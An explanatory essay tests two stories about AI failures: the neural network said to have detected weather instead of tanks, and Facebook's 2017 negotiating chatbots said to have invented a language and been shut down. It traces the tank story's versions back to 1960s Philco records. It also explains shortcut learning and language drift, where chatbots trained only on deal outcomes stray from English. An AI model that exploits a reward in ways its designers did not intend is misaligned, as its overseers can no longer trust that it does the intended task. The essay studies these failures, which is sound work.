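# Apocryphal stories of AI misbehavior: the neural network that detected weather instead of tanks, and the Facebook chatbots said to have invented a secret language

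## The two stories and the terms needed to check them

An apocryphal story is one of doubtful truth that people pass on as fact. Two well-known stories about artificial intelligence may fit this description. In the tank story, military researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot tanks, but it learned to recognize the weather instead. In the Facebook shutdown story, which newspapers reported in the summer of 2017, Facebook switched off two negotiating chatbots because they had invented their own language.

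Lecturers and textbook writers use the tank story to warn that a machine can learn the wrong lesson from its examples. People usually tell the Facebook shutdown story to warn about loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Either warning could be sound even if the story behind it never happened. To check the stories, readers need to know something about how such systems learn and to separate the claims that each story combines.

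### The stories as people usually tell them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gave a detailed version of the tank story in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*. The US Army wanted a neural network that could detect camouflaged enemy tanks. Researchers took 200 photographs, 100 of tanks hidden among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each group until it classified all 100 of those photos correctly, and it then classified the 100 they had kept back correctly too. The researchers handed their work to the Pentagon, which soon returned it, complaining that the network did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

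Yudkowsky had seen the story in several places, sometimes told as fact, but had never tracked down an original source. He called it a parable that "might or might not be fact." Other versions change the tanks, the cue the network detected, or the ending. Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post that quotes the 2008 version, asks whether the story happened or someone made it up to illustrate a point.

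Most people encountered the Facebook shutdown story as a headline. The Telegraph ran "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language," which Jeremy Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) quotes in a comparison with newer scares about chatbots. McKay's *Negotiating chatbots fool users, invent language, raise fears of AI* (2017) quoted several sites at the time, including one with the headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language." According to the story, which was much the same everywhere, Facebook had set two chatbots, Bob and Alice, to bargain over hats, balls and books, and the engineers shut them down after they drifted out of English into a private language.

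Many reports printed a sample of the conversation. In The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017), Bob says "i can i i everything else" and Alice answers "balls have zero to me," with "to me" repeated over and over. The newspaper later reworded its article, but Kirkpatrick (2017) had reposted the original opening on the robotics site Robohub on July 31. In that opening, the newspaper reported that Facebook "has shut down two artificial intelligences" that seemed to be chatting in a strange language only they understood.

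### How a classifier learns, and how people test it

The network in the tank story is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It receives each photograph as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. It multiplies these numbers by adjustable values called weights and combines the results into an output that stands for "tank" or "no tank." During training, a person supplies the correct label for each photo. Whenever the output is wrong, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough passes through the photos, the outputs match the labels.

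A perfect match on the training photos is weak evidence that a network will classify new ones correctly. Its weights may encode something like a list of special cases (photo 1 yes, photo 2 no) that is useless for any new picture. The examples constrain the result only loosely, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side. Such an image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and the number of possible rules for sorting them into two groups is 2 raised to that number. A hundred labeled photos determine the answer for only those hundred images. How the network classifies the rest depends on which rules the training procedure tends to favor, a tendency researchers call inductive bias.

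This is why researchers keep some examples out of training. Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this practice as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on: researchers split the data, do anything they like with the training set, and rank the systems on the test set. This kind of check is called a held-out test. Developers often set aside a third portion, the validation set, which they use during training to decide when to stop, so that the test set stays untouched until the end.

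The held-out test exists mainly to catch overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely that the system fails on new examples from the same source. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on machine learning in games, explains that any set of measurements contains both signal, the pattern worth learning, and noise, the accidents that will not recur. A network with too many weights for the number of examples can fit the noise as well as the signal, which makes it less accurate on new data. Common remedies are to supply more examples, use a smaller network, or stop training earlier.

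Overfitting cannot explain the failure in the tank story, because the network did generalize to new photos from the same collection. As Yudkowsky tells it, the researchers took the right precaution by testing the network on 100 photos it had not been trained on, and it classified them all correctly. A network that had only memorized its 100 training photos would have had to guess, and the chance of guessing all 100 correctly is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly one in 10³⁰.

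The fault in the tank story is dataset bias, a difference between the data that people have collected and the world in which they want to use the system. Take the rule "if it is cloudy, answer tank." In the researchers' photos, every tank has clouds over it and every empty forest has sun, so the rule is always right, on both the training half and the held-out half. Now suppose that half of the Pentagon's photos contain a tank, and that the same share *c* of photos is cloudy with or without one. The rule gets a fraction *c* of the tank photos right and a fraction 1 − *c* of the others. Its accuracy is ½*c* + ½(1 − *c*), which is one half for any value of *c*, so the story's numbers are at least consistent with each other.

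*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this distinction by sorting rules according to the data they work on. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on the held-out test data. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the collection. The intended rule works on all three. Shortcut learning is reliance on a cue that predicts the right answer in the collected data but not in general. Dataset bias makes such a cue available, and training determines whether the system relies on it.

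In a simple demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes were moved around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the positions. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended criterion. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller.

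Neither more data of the same kind nor a more powerful model helps with this. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news on which classifiers routinely score above 98%. The real articles all came from Reuters and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so a program could do well by recognizing the publisher. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. After Verma deleted it, along with other giveaways and thousands of duplicates, a program could still tell the two groups apart by house style, and the score fell only from 0.994 to 0.981, where 1 is perfect.

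Verma then tested the same classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of political claims. They scored between 0.54 and 0.57 at ranking false claims above true ones, where 0.5 is chance. Part of the drop may be because LIAR consists of short statements, while the classifiers were trained on whole articles. The simple model's score fell less when the topic changed within the original collection than it did on LIAR. The larger language model scored higher than the simple one on familiar material, but its score fell more when the topics changed.

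### Learning from a score

Facebook's chatbots require a different set of terms, because nobody can label each sentence of a negotiation as correct or incorrect. People can, however, measure how good a deal the negotiator got. Reinforcement learning uses such a measure as a score, called the reward. The system tries actions, which for a chatbot are words, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make actions that led to a higher reward more likely.

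This sort of practice requires an opponent, and thousands of conversations with human volunteers are slow and expensive. In self-play, the opponent is another machine. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the method by agents' interactions with copies or past versions of themselves. Self-play is best known from board games, where it helped produce programs that beat the world's strongest Go players. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) applied it to bargaining in *Deal or No Deal?*, the paper behind the Facebook shutdown story, after training their models to imitate human negotiators.

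The rules of Go limit a program to legal moves however long it plays against itself, but a chatbot can depart from the rules of English unless the people who design its training include them. If the reward depends only on the deal, an odd string of words that reliably gets a good deal from the other machine is rewarded as much as a well-formed sentence. Researchers call the result language drift, the movement of a system's messages away from normal human language when training rewards only success at a task. Drift can happen without the machines planning it or wanting secrecy, so it is unclear what a newspaper means when it reports that two chatbots "invented" a language.

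### Four claims in each story

Each story combines several claims. Some could be true and others false, and a single verdict on the whole story would not show which. For example, the fact-checking site Snopes examined the claim that "concerned" researchers "hurriedly abandoned" a chatbot program after they realized that the bots were inventing their own language. That sentence covers what the bots did, what the researchers did, how fast they did it and how they felt. Both stories can be divided into the same four claims.

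| Claim | Tank story | Facebook shutdown story |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment took place | Researchers trained a neural network for the US Army on photos with and without tanks | Facebook researchers trained two chatbots to negotiate with each other |
| The system behaved as described | It sorted every held-out photo correctly, then did no better than chance on the Pentagon's photos | The chatbots stopped using ordinary English and exchanged messages that only they understood |
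| The stated cause was the real one | The tank photos were cloudy and the others sunny, and the network had learned the weather | The chatbots had invented a language of their own |
| People reacted as described | The Pentagon complained and gave the system back | The researchers panicked and shut the chatbots down |

The claims about cause deserve the most suspicion, because it is easy to supply a cause afterwards. Even if a tank detector did fail at the Pentagon, weather would be only one of several possible explanations, since photographs from different days can also differ in shadows or film development. To show that clouds were responsible, the researchers would have needed to test the network on pictures of tanks in sunshine and of empty forest under cloud, and find that it got both wrong. Yudkowsky's version of the story includes no such test.

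The Facebook story makes claims about both how the researchers reacted and why. Researchers often stop training runs for ordinary reasons, such as a badly chosen setting. "Shut down" could mean ending one run, cancelling a project, or responding to an emergency, and only the last would have much to do with loss of control.

A story can describe a real kind of failure even if its events never happened. Verma's news classifiers made the mistake that the tank story attributes to the Army's network. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that collects versions of the tale, treats the existence of dataset bias and the truth of the anecdote as separate questions. A listener who knows that classifiers do learn the wrong cue may accept the anecdote for that reason alone, but a plausible mechanism is not evidence that the Army ran the experiment.

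The media scholar Simone Natale argues in *If software is narrative* (2018) that programs are opaque enough for people to give competing accounts of what they do, and that these accounts shape public debate and policy even when they distort how the program works. People could therefore have learned something true about machine learning from the tank story even if the detector was invented, and they could have been misled by an accurate transcript of the two chatbots.

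Dated written versions and archives help mainly to establish whether an experiment took place and when each detail entered the story. Original papers, data and code are evidence of how the system behaved and why. The best evidence for the reactions is what the people involved said or wrote at the time, while news reports record what the public heard. Later experiments can show that a type of failure happens, and under what conditions, but not that it happened to the Army or to Facebook.

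## What the written versions of the tank story show about its origin

Several people have looked for the experiment behind the tank story, but none has found a report of it. Jeff Kaufman searched for it in December 2015 for his post *Detecting Tanks*, drawing on earlier research by commenters on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. One commenter had suggested that the source was a set of images that researchers collected at Fort Carson, an Army base in Colorado, and described in a November 1993 report. Kaufman ruled this out because the story had already appeared in print in 1992. Other commenters followed a citation to a 1996 textbook, *Building Neural Networks*, but the closest matches they found were a passage on classifying tanks in radar images and an anecdote about an aircraft-recognition system that had only learned to find the darkest part of the picture.

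Kaufman concluded that someone had probably made the story up. Even the earliest tellers called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, although Kaufman estimated that the events could have happened only five to ten years before 1992. The story also lets listeners feel superior to people who were experts at the time. Many people would have worked on such a project, yet nobody had come forward to correct the story.

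In October 2017 Kaufman added a correction after a reader found a 1964 paper by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall on recognizing tanks. People had been working on the problem much earlier than Kaufman thought. This weakens the argument from the word "legend," since thirty years is long enough for a real event to become one. The argument from silence was also out of date, because the computer scientist Edward Fredkin had claimed in 2013 to be the source of the story.

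Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the widest search for the story's origin, published as *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Branwen's first attempt failed, and several other people looked without success for more than five years. Branwen then searched Google, Google Books, Google Scholar, the pirate library Libgen, LessWrong, Twitter and the forum Hacker News, and collected some two dozen versions. Most of the tellers give no source. The rest cite something fairly recent, such as the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and longtime critic of AI research, who cited nobody.

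### The versions in order

The earliest trace of the story is Chris Brew's October 2017 recollection of hearing it in 1984 "with pigeons instead of neural nets." An anonymous reader told Branwen of hearing about the tank failure in 1990 from a lecturer on a master's course. Both were recalling something decades old, so the years are approximate. If Brew is right, the story was circulating by the mid-1980s and did not have to involve a machine.

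The first telling with a firm date was on television. Branwen found a similar story about 34 minutes into the fourth episode of *The Machine That Changed the World*, a BBC documentary series about computers, and thinks Dreyfus was telling it. Branwen dates the broadcast to November 8, 1991, while the streaming site Plex lists the episode, *The Thinking Machine*, under December 7. Both dates are earlier than the first printed version.

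Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published that version the following year in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992). They introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications." Connectionism is the attempt to model intelligence with neural networks. In their telling, the army photographed some woods without tanks, then the same woods with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The network learned to separate the two sets and also succeeded on held-out pictures. To make sure, the researchers took more pictures in the same woods, and the network failed completely on them. Someone finally noticed that the sun had been shining in the original tank pictures and not in the others, so the network had learned to recognize woods with shadows.

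The story appears again in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the revised edition of a book from 1972. Dreyfus (1992) used nearly the same words there but, as Kaufman noticed, dropped "the legend of" and so presented the story as fact. Dreyfus also added that the army took the tank pictures "on a later day." The neighboring paragraphs have notes for a network that learned to read text aloud and for a joke encyclopedia in a story by Borges, but there is no note for the tanks. Dreyfus credits Stuart with a large share in this part of the book, so the article and the book count as one source.

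The 1972 edition does not contain the story. Dreyfus was already attacking the claims of AI researchers in that edition, and a failed Army project would have supported his argument, so the omission is some reason to think he had not yet heard the story.

In April 1994 Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell retold the story in a tutorial on using neural networks to analyze chemical data. They attributed it to the BBC science program *Horizon* but gave no title or date. They may have misremembered the 1991 series, or there may have been another broadcast. A book on data analysis published in 2000 repeats their version almost word for word.

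That September, Fernando Pereira of AT&T Bell Laboratories asked in RISKS Digest (1994), an email forum on the dangers of computer systems, whether anyone knew if the story was true. The forum was discussing whether a bank could hide illegal discrimination inside a neural network, and Pereira's main point was that developers should document how a model performs on held-out data. He mentioned the tanks in parentheses at the end, as a "possibly apocryphal story" about a US defense contractor. In his version, the client supplied the new images on which the network failed, and the cue was a difference in average intensity. He did not mention weather. The contents list of the September 27 issue shows no reply.

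Neil Fraser (1998) supplied many of the details people now know in a version he published on the web. In his version, set in the 1980s, the Pentagon wanted to fit each tank with a camera and a computer that would warn the crew of threats. The researchers took 200 photos and locked half of them in a vault. The network passed a test on the vault photos, but the Pentagon was suspicious and ordered a new set, on which the results were random. Fraser admitted that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter," because it illustrated how hard it is to understand a trained network.

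A computer architecture textbook by Linda Null and Julie Lobur, first published in 2003, has the same 200 photos as Fraser's version, with half of each group kept "secret," and the same suspicious Pentagon. It ends with the same joke, in which the authorities become the "proud owner" of an expensive weather detector. Null and Lobur almost certainly took the story from Fraser or from a common source, but they left out Fraser's doubt and told students that the US military had carried out exactly this project. Yudkowsky's 2008 version is related, since it also has 200 photos and a complaint from the Pentagon.

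The weather also differs between versions. In every pre-1998 version Branwen collected that mentions the weather, the tanks are in sunshine and the empty woods are under cloud. Fraser, Null and Lobur, and Yudkowsky reverse this. Someone retelling the story from memory could easily switch the two, but someone copying from a report of the experiment would have had no reason to.

Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, told the tank story on camera in January 2011, in Web of Stories' *Why we should publish failures in AI research*. He began with a different case. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early type of neural network, to look at pages of printed music and tell chorales by Bach from chorales by students at the local conservatory. Minsky noticed that one set had a single whole note in a bottom corner where the other usually had four quarter notes. The friend checked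 the data and told Minsky that the machine was indeed using this difference.

Minsky then says that something similar happened at "one of our research institutions" in the United States. A perceptron had learned to separate pictures of a forest with camouflaged tanks from pictures without them, and it made no mistakes. A few hours later the researchers discovered that the two rolls of film had been developed differently. One set of pictures was slightly darker, and the perceptron was measuring the total amount of light.

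### How far the versions disagree

Branwen lists more than a dozen points on which the tellers contradict one another. The table compares versions that show the range of these differences, including four that Branwen quotes: lecture notes from Rice University (2002), an essay by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2006), Gordon Rugg's introduction to statistics (2007) and Blay Whitby's beginner's guide to AI (2012).

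| Version | When | Who | Photos | Telltale cue | How the failure came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Early days of the perceptron | The army | Same woods, with and without tanks | Shadows (tanks in sun) | Researchers took more pictures to make sure |
| Pereira in RISKS Digest, 1994 | No date | US defense contractor | Scenes, some with camouflaged tanks | Average intensity | Client supplied new images |
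| Fraser, 1998 | 1980s | The Pentagon | 200 photos of trees, half with tanks | Color of the sky (tanks under cloud) | Pentagon ordered new photos |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Desert Storm (1991) | US military | Flattering photos of friendly tanks, spy photos of enemy ones | Blue sky and sharpness | Robot tanks shot at everything or nothing in a trial |
| Hayles, 2006 | No date | The army | Real tanks and plywood cutouts | Clouds | Test on a third set |
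| Rugg, 2007 | No date | NATO researchers | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sun or gray steppe | Demonstration to the military went wrong |
| Minsky in Web of Stories, 2011 | Perceptron era | A US research institution | Forest, with and without camouflaged tanks | Development of the film | Researchers noticed within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | No date | A research team | Army range, with and without tanks | Angle of shadows, morning or afternoon | Network answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank completely |

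The list is also incomplete. A November 2001 blog post, USS Clueless' *Stardate 20011113.1448* (2001), has a version that Branwen does not quote, in which the photos are aerial reconnaissance shots of Warsaw Pact and NATO tanks and somebody solves the mystery by analyzing the contents of the network.

Some of the changes alter the story's lesson. Several tellers leave out the successful test on held-out pictures and say the network failed on the first pictures outside the training set. That failure could just as well be overfitting as dataset bias, and some of the tellers do not seem to notice the difference.

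Doubt about the story also comes and goes between versions. Rugg thought it was probably an urban legend, Hayles called it "perhaps apocryphal," and Whitby called it a myth, but a 2001 book on cellular automata describes it as a mistake the Army made "recently." The *New York Times* called the story a "classic parable" in 2017 and then told it as something the Army had done. Even Branwen's essay debunking the story has become a record of the event. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, includes the essay as *Report 422* under an incident titled "Image Classification of Battle Tanks."

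### Fredkin's question

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes in full a February 2013 email to Yudkowsky in which Fredkin wrote that the story "comes from me." He recalled hearing a paper at a meeting in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. After the talk, he stood up and said it was obvious that "the picture with the tanks was made on a sunny day" and the other picture, of the same field without tanks, on a cloudy one. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

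The setting is plausible because in the early 1960s Fredkin was running a Los Angeles company that worked on computer imaging, much of it for the military. But the email describes someone raising an objection, not finding a failure. Fredkin does not name the speaker or mention a reply, a second batch of photos or a complaint from the Pentagon. Branwen argues that Fredkin would probably have heard if anyone had confirmed his suspicion, and would have told Yudkowsky. This argument is reasonable but weak, since the email is a single paragraph and the Army classified at least some research of this kind.

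From this email Branwen builds a seven-step account of how a question could have become a story:

1. **The talk.** Kanal and Randall present their early work on small aerial pictures of tanks, sometime between 1960 and 1963, and Fredkin is in the audience. Kanal's recollections from 1991 and the 1964 paper confirm that they did such work, at the company Philco-Ford. That Fredkin heard them is conjecture. He remembered someone training a random net, whereas Kanal wrote that the Philco team estimated its weights statistically instead of by iterative training.
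2. **The question.** Fredkin asks whether the machine is detecting brightness. His email is the only evidence for this.
3. **No answer.** Nobody in the room can settle the point. This is conjecture, as is Branwen's suggestion that the question may have influenced how Kanal and Randall processed their pictures for the 1964 paper.
4. **The anecdote.** Fredkin or someone else in the audience repeats the objection, and in the retelling the possible flaw becomes an actual one. No document records this.
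5. **The spread.** The researchers never correct the rumor, because the Army has classified their final reports and the money has gone to another group. Kanal confirms the classification and the loss of funding. There is no evidence that a rumor existed in the 1960s for them to correct.
6. **The changes.** A story that ends with "it was only detecting brightness" needs an explanation of why the brightness differed and how anyone found out, so tellers invent one. The later versions do show tellers changing details freely, but none survives from the two decades in which the story would have taken shape.
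7. **The standard version.** The story reaches Dreyfus, who fixes it in print. The publication is certain, but how Dreyfus came by the story is unknown.

Branwen's explanation depends on the fourth step. Fredkin's email describes a question from the early 1960s, and Dreyfus told a finished story in the early 1990s, so Branwen has to guess how one became the other. It is a good guess because it requires only an ordinary slip of memory or a little exaggeration, and it explains why nobody can find a report of the failure.

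The seventh step overstates Dreyfus's influence. Branwen expects careful writers to return to the Dreyfus version, but Fraser's version, with 200 photos and tanks photographed on cloudy days, became a second standard, and Yudkowsky made it the familiar one in discussions of AI risk. Pereira and Minsky also told versions in which the network measured overall brightness, as Fredkin had suggested, although neither mentioned the weather. They may have drawn on talk among researchers that did not originate with Dreyfus.

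Branwen thinks it unlikely that the story came from some other Army project, because after fifty years one would expect spin-offs or declassified reports. Tanks do not seem to have been a major subject of early neural network research. Most of Branwen's searches for papers on neural networks and tanks turned up papers about the tanks chemists use to mix liquids.

### Minsky as the source

Some readers think the story comes from Minsky instead. He set it in the perceptron era, when such an experiment was most likely, and he had himself caught a machine making the same kind of mistake. Tom White recalled in 2017 that Minsky told a version of it to MIT classes about twenty years earlier, long before the 2011 recording, and that the results were supposedly classified. If White remembered correctly, that detail fits the Philco project, whose final reports the Army classified.

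The recording is better evidence for the music story than for the tank story. Minsky examined the music himself and knew the man who had built the machine. He gives no name, place or date for the tanks and doesn't claim to have been present. He seems to be passing on a story, and in so small a field it could have come from Fredkin.

The tank story is also missing from the transcript of a long 1990 interview with Minsky for the same television series, which the Boston broadcaster WGBH keeps in its archive. Minsky complained in the interview that neural network research consisted of "anecdotes" and that people did not publish what their networks could not do. Minsky added that when a network succeeded at something, the problem was probably easier than its builders had thought. The tank story would have illustrated that point well, but its absence is weak evidence, since people do not tell every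 story they know in every interview.

A more modest view is that something like the tank story probably did happen somewhere. The Bach case makes this easier to believe because it is a first-hand account of a perceptron with an easy cue available, although the friend's check showed only that the notes in the corner separated the two sets of pages, not that the perceptron relied on them. It would also be surprising if no military contractor had ever photographed tanks one day and empty fields the next. Branwen accepts that a similar failure could have happened, but that is not evidence for the vault, the Pentagon or the 200 photos.

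### How much the method can prove

Branwen's case rests partly on comparing the tank story with a typical urban legend. The story has nearly all the features of one. Such legends have a clear dramatic arc, play on a common fear and carry a moral. Their tellers claim that they are true but heard them from a friend of a friend, and tend to attach them to a respected institution such as the US military. The legends spread mainly by word of mouth, exist in contradictory versions full of overly exact details, and often contain a grain of truth. Even people who doubt them pass them on because they are such good stories.

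A true story could also fit most of this evidence. Branwen mentions another piece of AI folklore, that the founders of the field thought one graduate student could solve computer vision in a summer, and traces it to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. That proposal was for ten people to spend two months making a significant advance on one or more problems. In the 1990 interview, Minsky gave a different origin for what sounds like the same tale. He said he had put a freshman, Gerald Sussman, in charge of a struggling vision project for one summer, and later read that the student had been a graduate. So this legend may come from a real event, in which case a researcher who knew only the proposal would have picked the wrong source. Fredkin's question could likewise be the wrong source for the tank story.

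The contradictions cast more doubt on the details than on the basic event. The versions disagree about whether the photos showed plywood cutouts, Soviet armor or empty woods, and about whether the failure was discovered within hours or at a disastrous demonstration. At most one version can be right on each point, and no one can know which. Many of the tellers plainly copied from one another, so the two dozen versions are not all independent. Nobody in Branwen's collection claims to have worked on the network that failed. Kanal, who did work on recognizing tanks, wrote that the method "worked well enough in practice" for the Army to classify the reports.

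The failure to find a source is some evidence against the story because so many people have looked for one, but they looked mostly in digitized books, papers and web pages, some of which they could read only in snippets. A real failure that the Army classified, or that embarrassed researchers never wrote up, would not appear in those sources. Branwen's firmer conclusion, that the story is "definitely not real as usually told," holds up if it is taken to reject only the usual versions of the story.

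Fredkin's memory of the meeting is old, and a published version of the story may also have influenced it. His email begins by referring to the story, so he already knew it when he wrote. His tanks are in sunshine, as in the versions from before 1998. He may have remembered the original detail or taken it from Dreyfus. A program from the Los Angeles meeting, with the speaker's name and the title of the paper, would help to show which.

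## What 1960s records say about machines trained to find tanks

In the early 1960s, engineers at Philco, an electronics company with Army contracts, built a machine to find tanks in pictures. It correctly sorted every picture they had kept back for testing. The fullest public account of the machine, in Nilsson's (2010) history of artificial intelligence, mentions no failure. Nilsson had worked on a rival project at the time and exchanged emails with two of the Philco engineers in 2007.

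### Philco's tank detector

Several defense companies were then trying to automate the search for targets in aerial photographs. Nilsson names five with substantial programs and describes Philco's as representative. Laveen Kanal, Neil Randall and Thomas Harley worked on Philco's program.

A U-2 spy plane took the pictures on nine-inch-wide film during Army tank maneuvers at Fort Drum, New York. Philco's scanner read one small patch of a negative at a time. Some patches contained an M-48 tank, always in the same position and at the same size, and the others showed terrain without a tank. The equipment then strengthened the edges in the patch and reduced it to a grid of 1s and 0s, which was 22 by 12 in the first system and 32 by 32 in later ones.

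Next, the machine divided the grid into 24 overlapping blocks of 8 by 8 and classified each block as containing part of a tank or not. A block had 64 values, *x*₁ to *x*₆₄, each 0 or 1. The machine multiplied each value by a weight and classified the block as "tank" if the total *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₆₄*x*₆₄ exceeded a threshold. A patch's score was the number of its blocks classified as "tank", from 0 to 24.

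The engineers calculated the weights from 100 training patches, 50 with tanks and 50 without. In an early version, each weight was a resistor that set how much current passed, and the circuit added up the currents. Harley stressed to Nilsson that this machine had no built-in computer. Another version ran as a program on Philco's computer.

For the test, the engineers used 100 different patches, again 50 with tanks and 50 without. Every patch with a tank got at least 11 votes and no patch without one got more than 7, so any cutoff from 8 to 11 would have sorted all 100 correctly. In almost half of the patches, all 24 blocks voted correctly. Kanal and Randall wrote that the performance "exceeded all expectations."

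Overfitting was a danger because the machine had 1,536 weights (24 blocks of 64) and the engineers had only 100 pictures from which to set them. The held-out test is evidence against overfitting, but not against dataset bias. Nilsson also calls the task rather easy, because someone had already isolated each tank and lined it up.

An operational machine would have had to search whole frames, most of which contain no tanks. A machine that wrongly reported a tank in 5% of empty patches would have had about one chance in 13 of getting through 50 empty test patches without a false alarm (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08), but on real film it would have raised about 50 false alarms for every thousand empty patches. So a machine could pass Philco's test and still disappoint the Army for reasons unrelated to the weather.

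### How closely Philco's experiment matches the legend

Philco's numbers, and its perfect score on the pictures kept back for testing, exactly match those in Neil Fraser's 1998 version of the tank story and in Yudkowsky's. The match is weaker evidence than it seems.

The written versions by Dreyfus and Pereira, which are older than Fraser's, give no numbers. If the count of photos came from Philco by word of mouth, people would have had to repeat it for more than thirty years before anyone wrote it into the story. Someone could instead have added it later after reading one of Philco's papers, or made it up, since fifty of each is an obvious choice for an invented experiment.

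Fraser's account differs from the Philco work in other ways. His researchers photograph tanks hidden behind trees, whereas Philco's film was shot from a plane. His network changes its weights whenever it makes a mistake, while Philco's engineers calculated their machine's weights from statistics. Most importantly, nothing published about the Philco machine mentions a second set of pictures on which it failed.

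In a 1991 recollection quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Kanal said the Army classified the final reports because the method worked, which is some evidence against such a failure. The project had been unclassified until then, so the decision looks like a response to the results. But Kanal was describing his own work almost thirty years later, and the Army could have had other reasons for secrecy. Harley told Nilsson only that the Defense Department had sponsored most of Philco's work on pattern recognition and that the reports were not available to the public.

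### What the edge filter could remove

Gwern Branwen doubts that Philco's machine could have learned to detect overall brightness, mainly because the engineers used a Laplacian, an operation that picks out edges by comparing each pixel with its neighbors. According to a 1962 Philco report that Branwen quotes, the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale."

A simple form of the Laplacian multiplies a pixel's value by four and subtracts the values of the four pixels around it. If the center pixel is 120 and its neighbors are all 100, the result is 80.

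| Picture | Center | Each neighbor | 4 × center − sum of neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 100 | 480 − 400 = 80 |
| 40 added to every pixel | 160 | 140 | 640 − 560 = 80 |
| Every pixel doubled | 240 | 200 | 960 − 800 = 160 |

The filter removes anything that adds the same amount to every pixel, as a thin, even haze roughly does, but it does not remove a change in contrast. Stronger sunlight acts more like multiplying each pixel's brightness than adding to it, because the ground reflects a fixed share of the light that falls on it. If the light doubles, a pale road and a dark bush both become twice as bright, and the difference between them doubles too.

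Over much of a negative's range, its darkness rises with the logarithm of the light, so doubling the light adds a constant amount of darkness. The filter would have removed this change if Philco's scanner measured darkness on this logarithmic scale, but not if it measured the light passing through the negative. Developing film for longer also increases its contrast, so the filter might not have removed the difference between two rolls of film that Marvin Minsky blamed in his version of the story.

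The result also depends on how the machine turned the filtered values into 1s and 0s. With a cutoff of 100, the pixel in the example becomes 0 in the original picture and 1 in the doubled one. A picture with more contrast would then contain more 1s, and a block could vote "tank" just because it had many of them. With a cutoff of zero, the pixel is 1 in both pictures and the difference in contrast disappears. Branwen found Kanal and Randall's description of this step hard to follow, so the argument from the filter is incomplete at its most important step.

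An edge filter would not have prevented the failure in the Dreyfus brothers' version, where the cue was shadows. The filter makes the edges of shadows stand out, and no cutoff would have changed that. On a sunny day, tanks, bushes and banks of earth all cast sharp shadows, which are faint or absent under an even layer of cloud. If the engineers had taken all their tank patches from film shot in sunshine and all the others from film shot under cloud, the machine could have relied on the number of sharp edges.

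That the pictures came from a U-2 is a better reason to doubt that Philco's machine learned the weather. A U-2 flies far above the clouds, so solid cloud would have hidden the field as well as the tanks. Branwen inferred from the pictures that the camera had been too low for clouds to appear, which does not fit with a U-2. The sun's height, haze and exposure could still have varied between flights, but Nilsson writes that the pictures without tanks looked much like the others except for the missing tank. He does not say whether the engineers cut both kinds of patch from the same frames. If they did, the weather was the same in both, and the machine could not have used it to tell them apart.

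### Other machines that looked for military targets

Branwen's case for Philco depends partly on the view that few other early projects dealt with tanks, but records of several other military projects survive.

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) was building learning machines for the Army's laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. The project's first report, *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*, dates from around 1960. It describes ways of simplifying aerial photographs before feeding them to a recognition machine, but its plans for these photographs do not single out tanks. It also describes a small experimental machine with an 8-by-8 grid of inputs, which would at first use perceptron logic. The project led to a larger machine, MINOS II, and Nilsson co-wrote one of the project's progress reports in 1962. SRI's group later became better known for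 reading hand-printed characters.

The CIA's photo center had its own perceptron program, which *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) reconstructs from declassified files. The center's analysts were working huge amounts of overtime to examine film from spy planes and satellites. In March 1963, with the Navy about to stop paying for the perceptron, the center's director, Arthur Lundahl, asked his head of research, John Cain, whether the center should support it. The center worked on the perceptron in secret from 1963 through 1966.

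The staff attended two briefings that month and collected papers about the machines into the CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963). One paper describes a system in which a computer would find objects in an aerial photograph, cut each one out as a black silhouette, turn it to a standard position and pass it to a perceptron. In a trial of the last stage, the perceptron correctly identified 444 of 450 silhouettes of aircraft, ships, buildings and "tanks," including 59 of the 60 tanks.

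These may not have been armored vehicles, because the paper elsewhere lists storage tanks among the objects to be found. The silhouettes were artificial, with no sky or lighting, so the perceptron could not have learned the weather from them.

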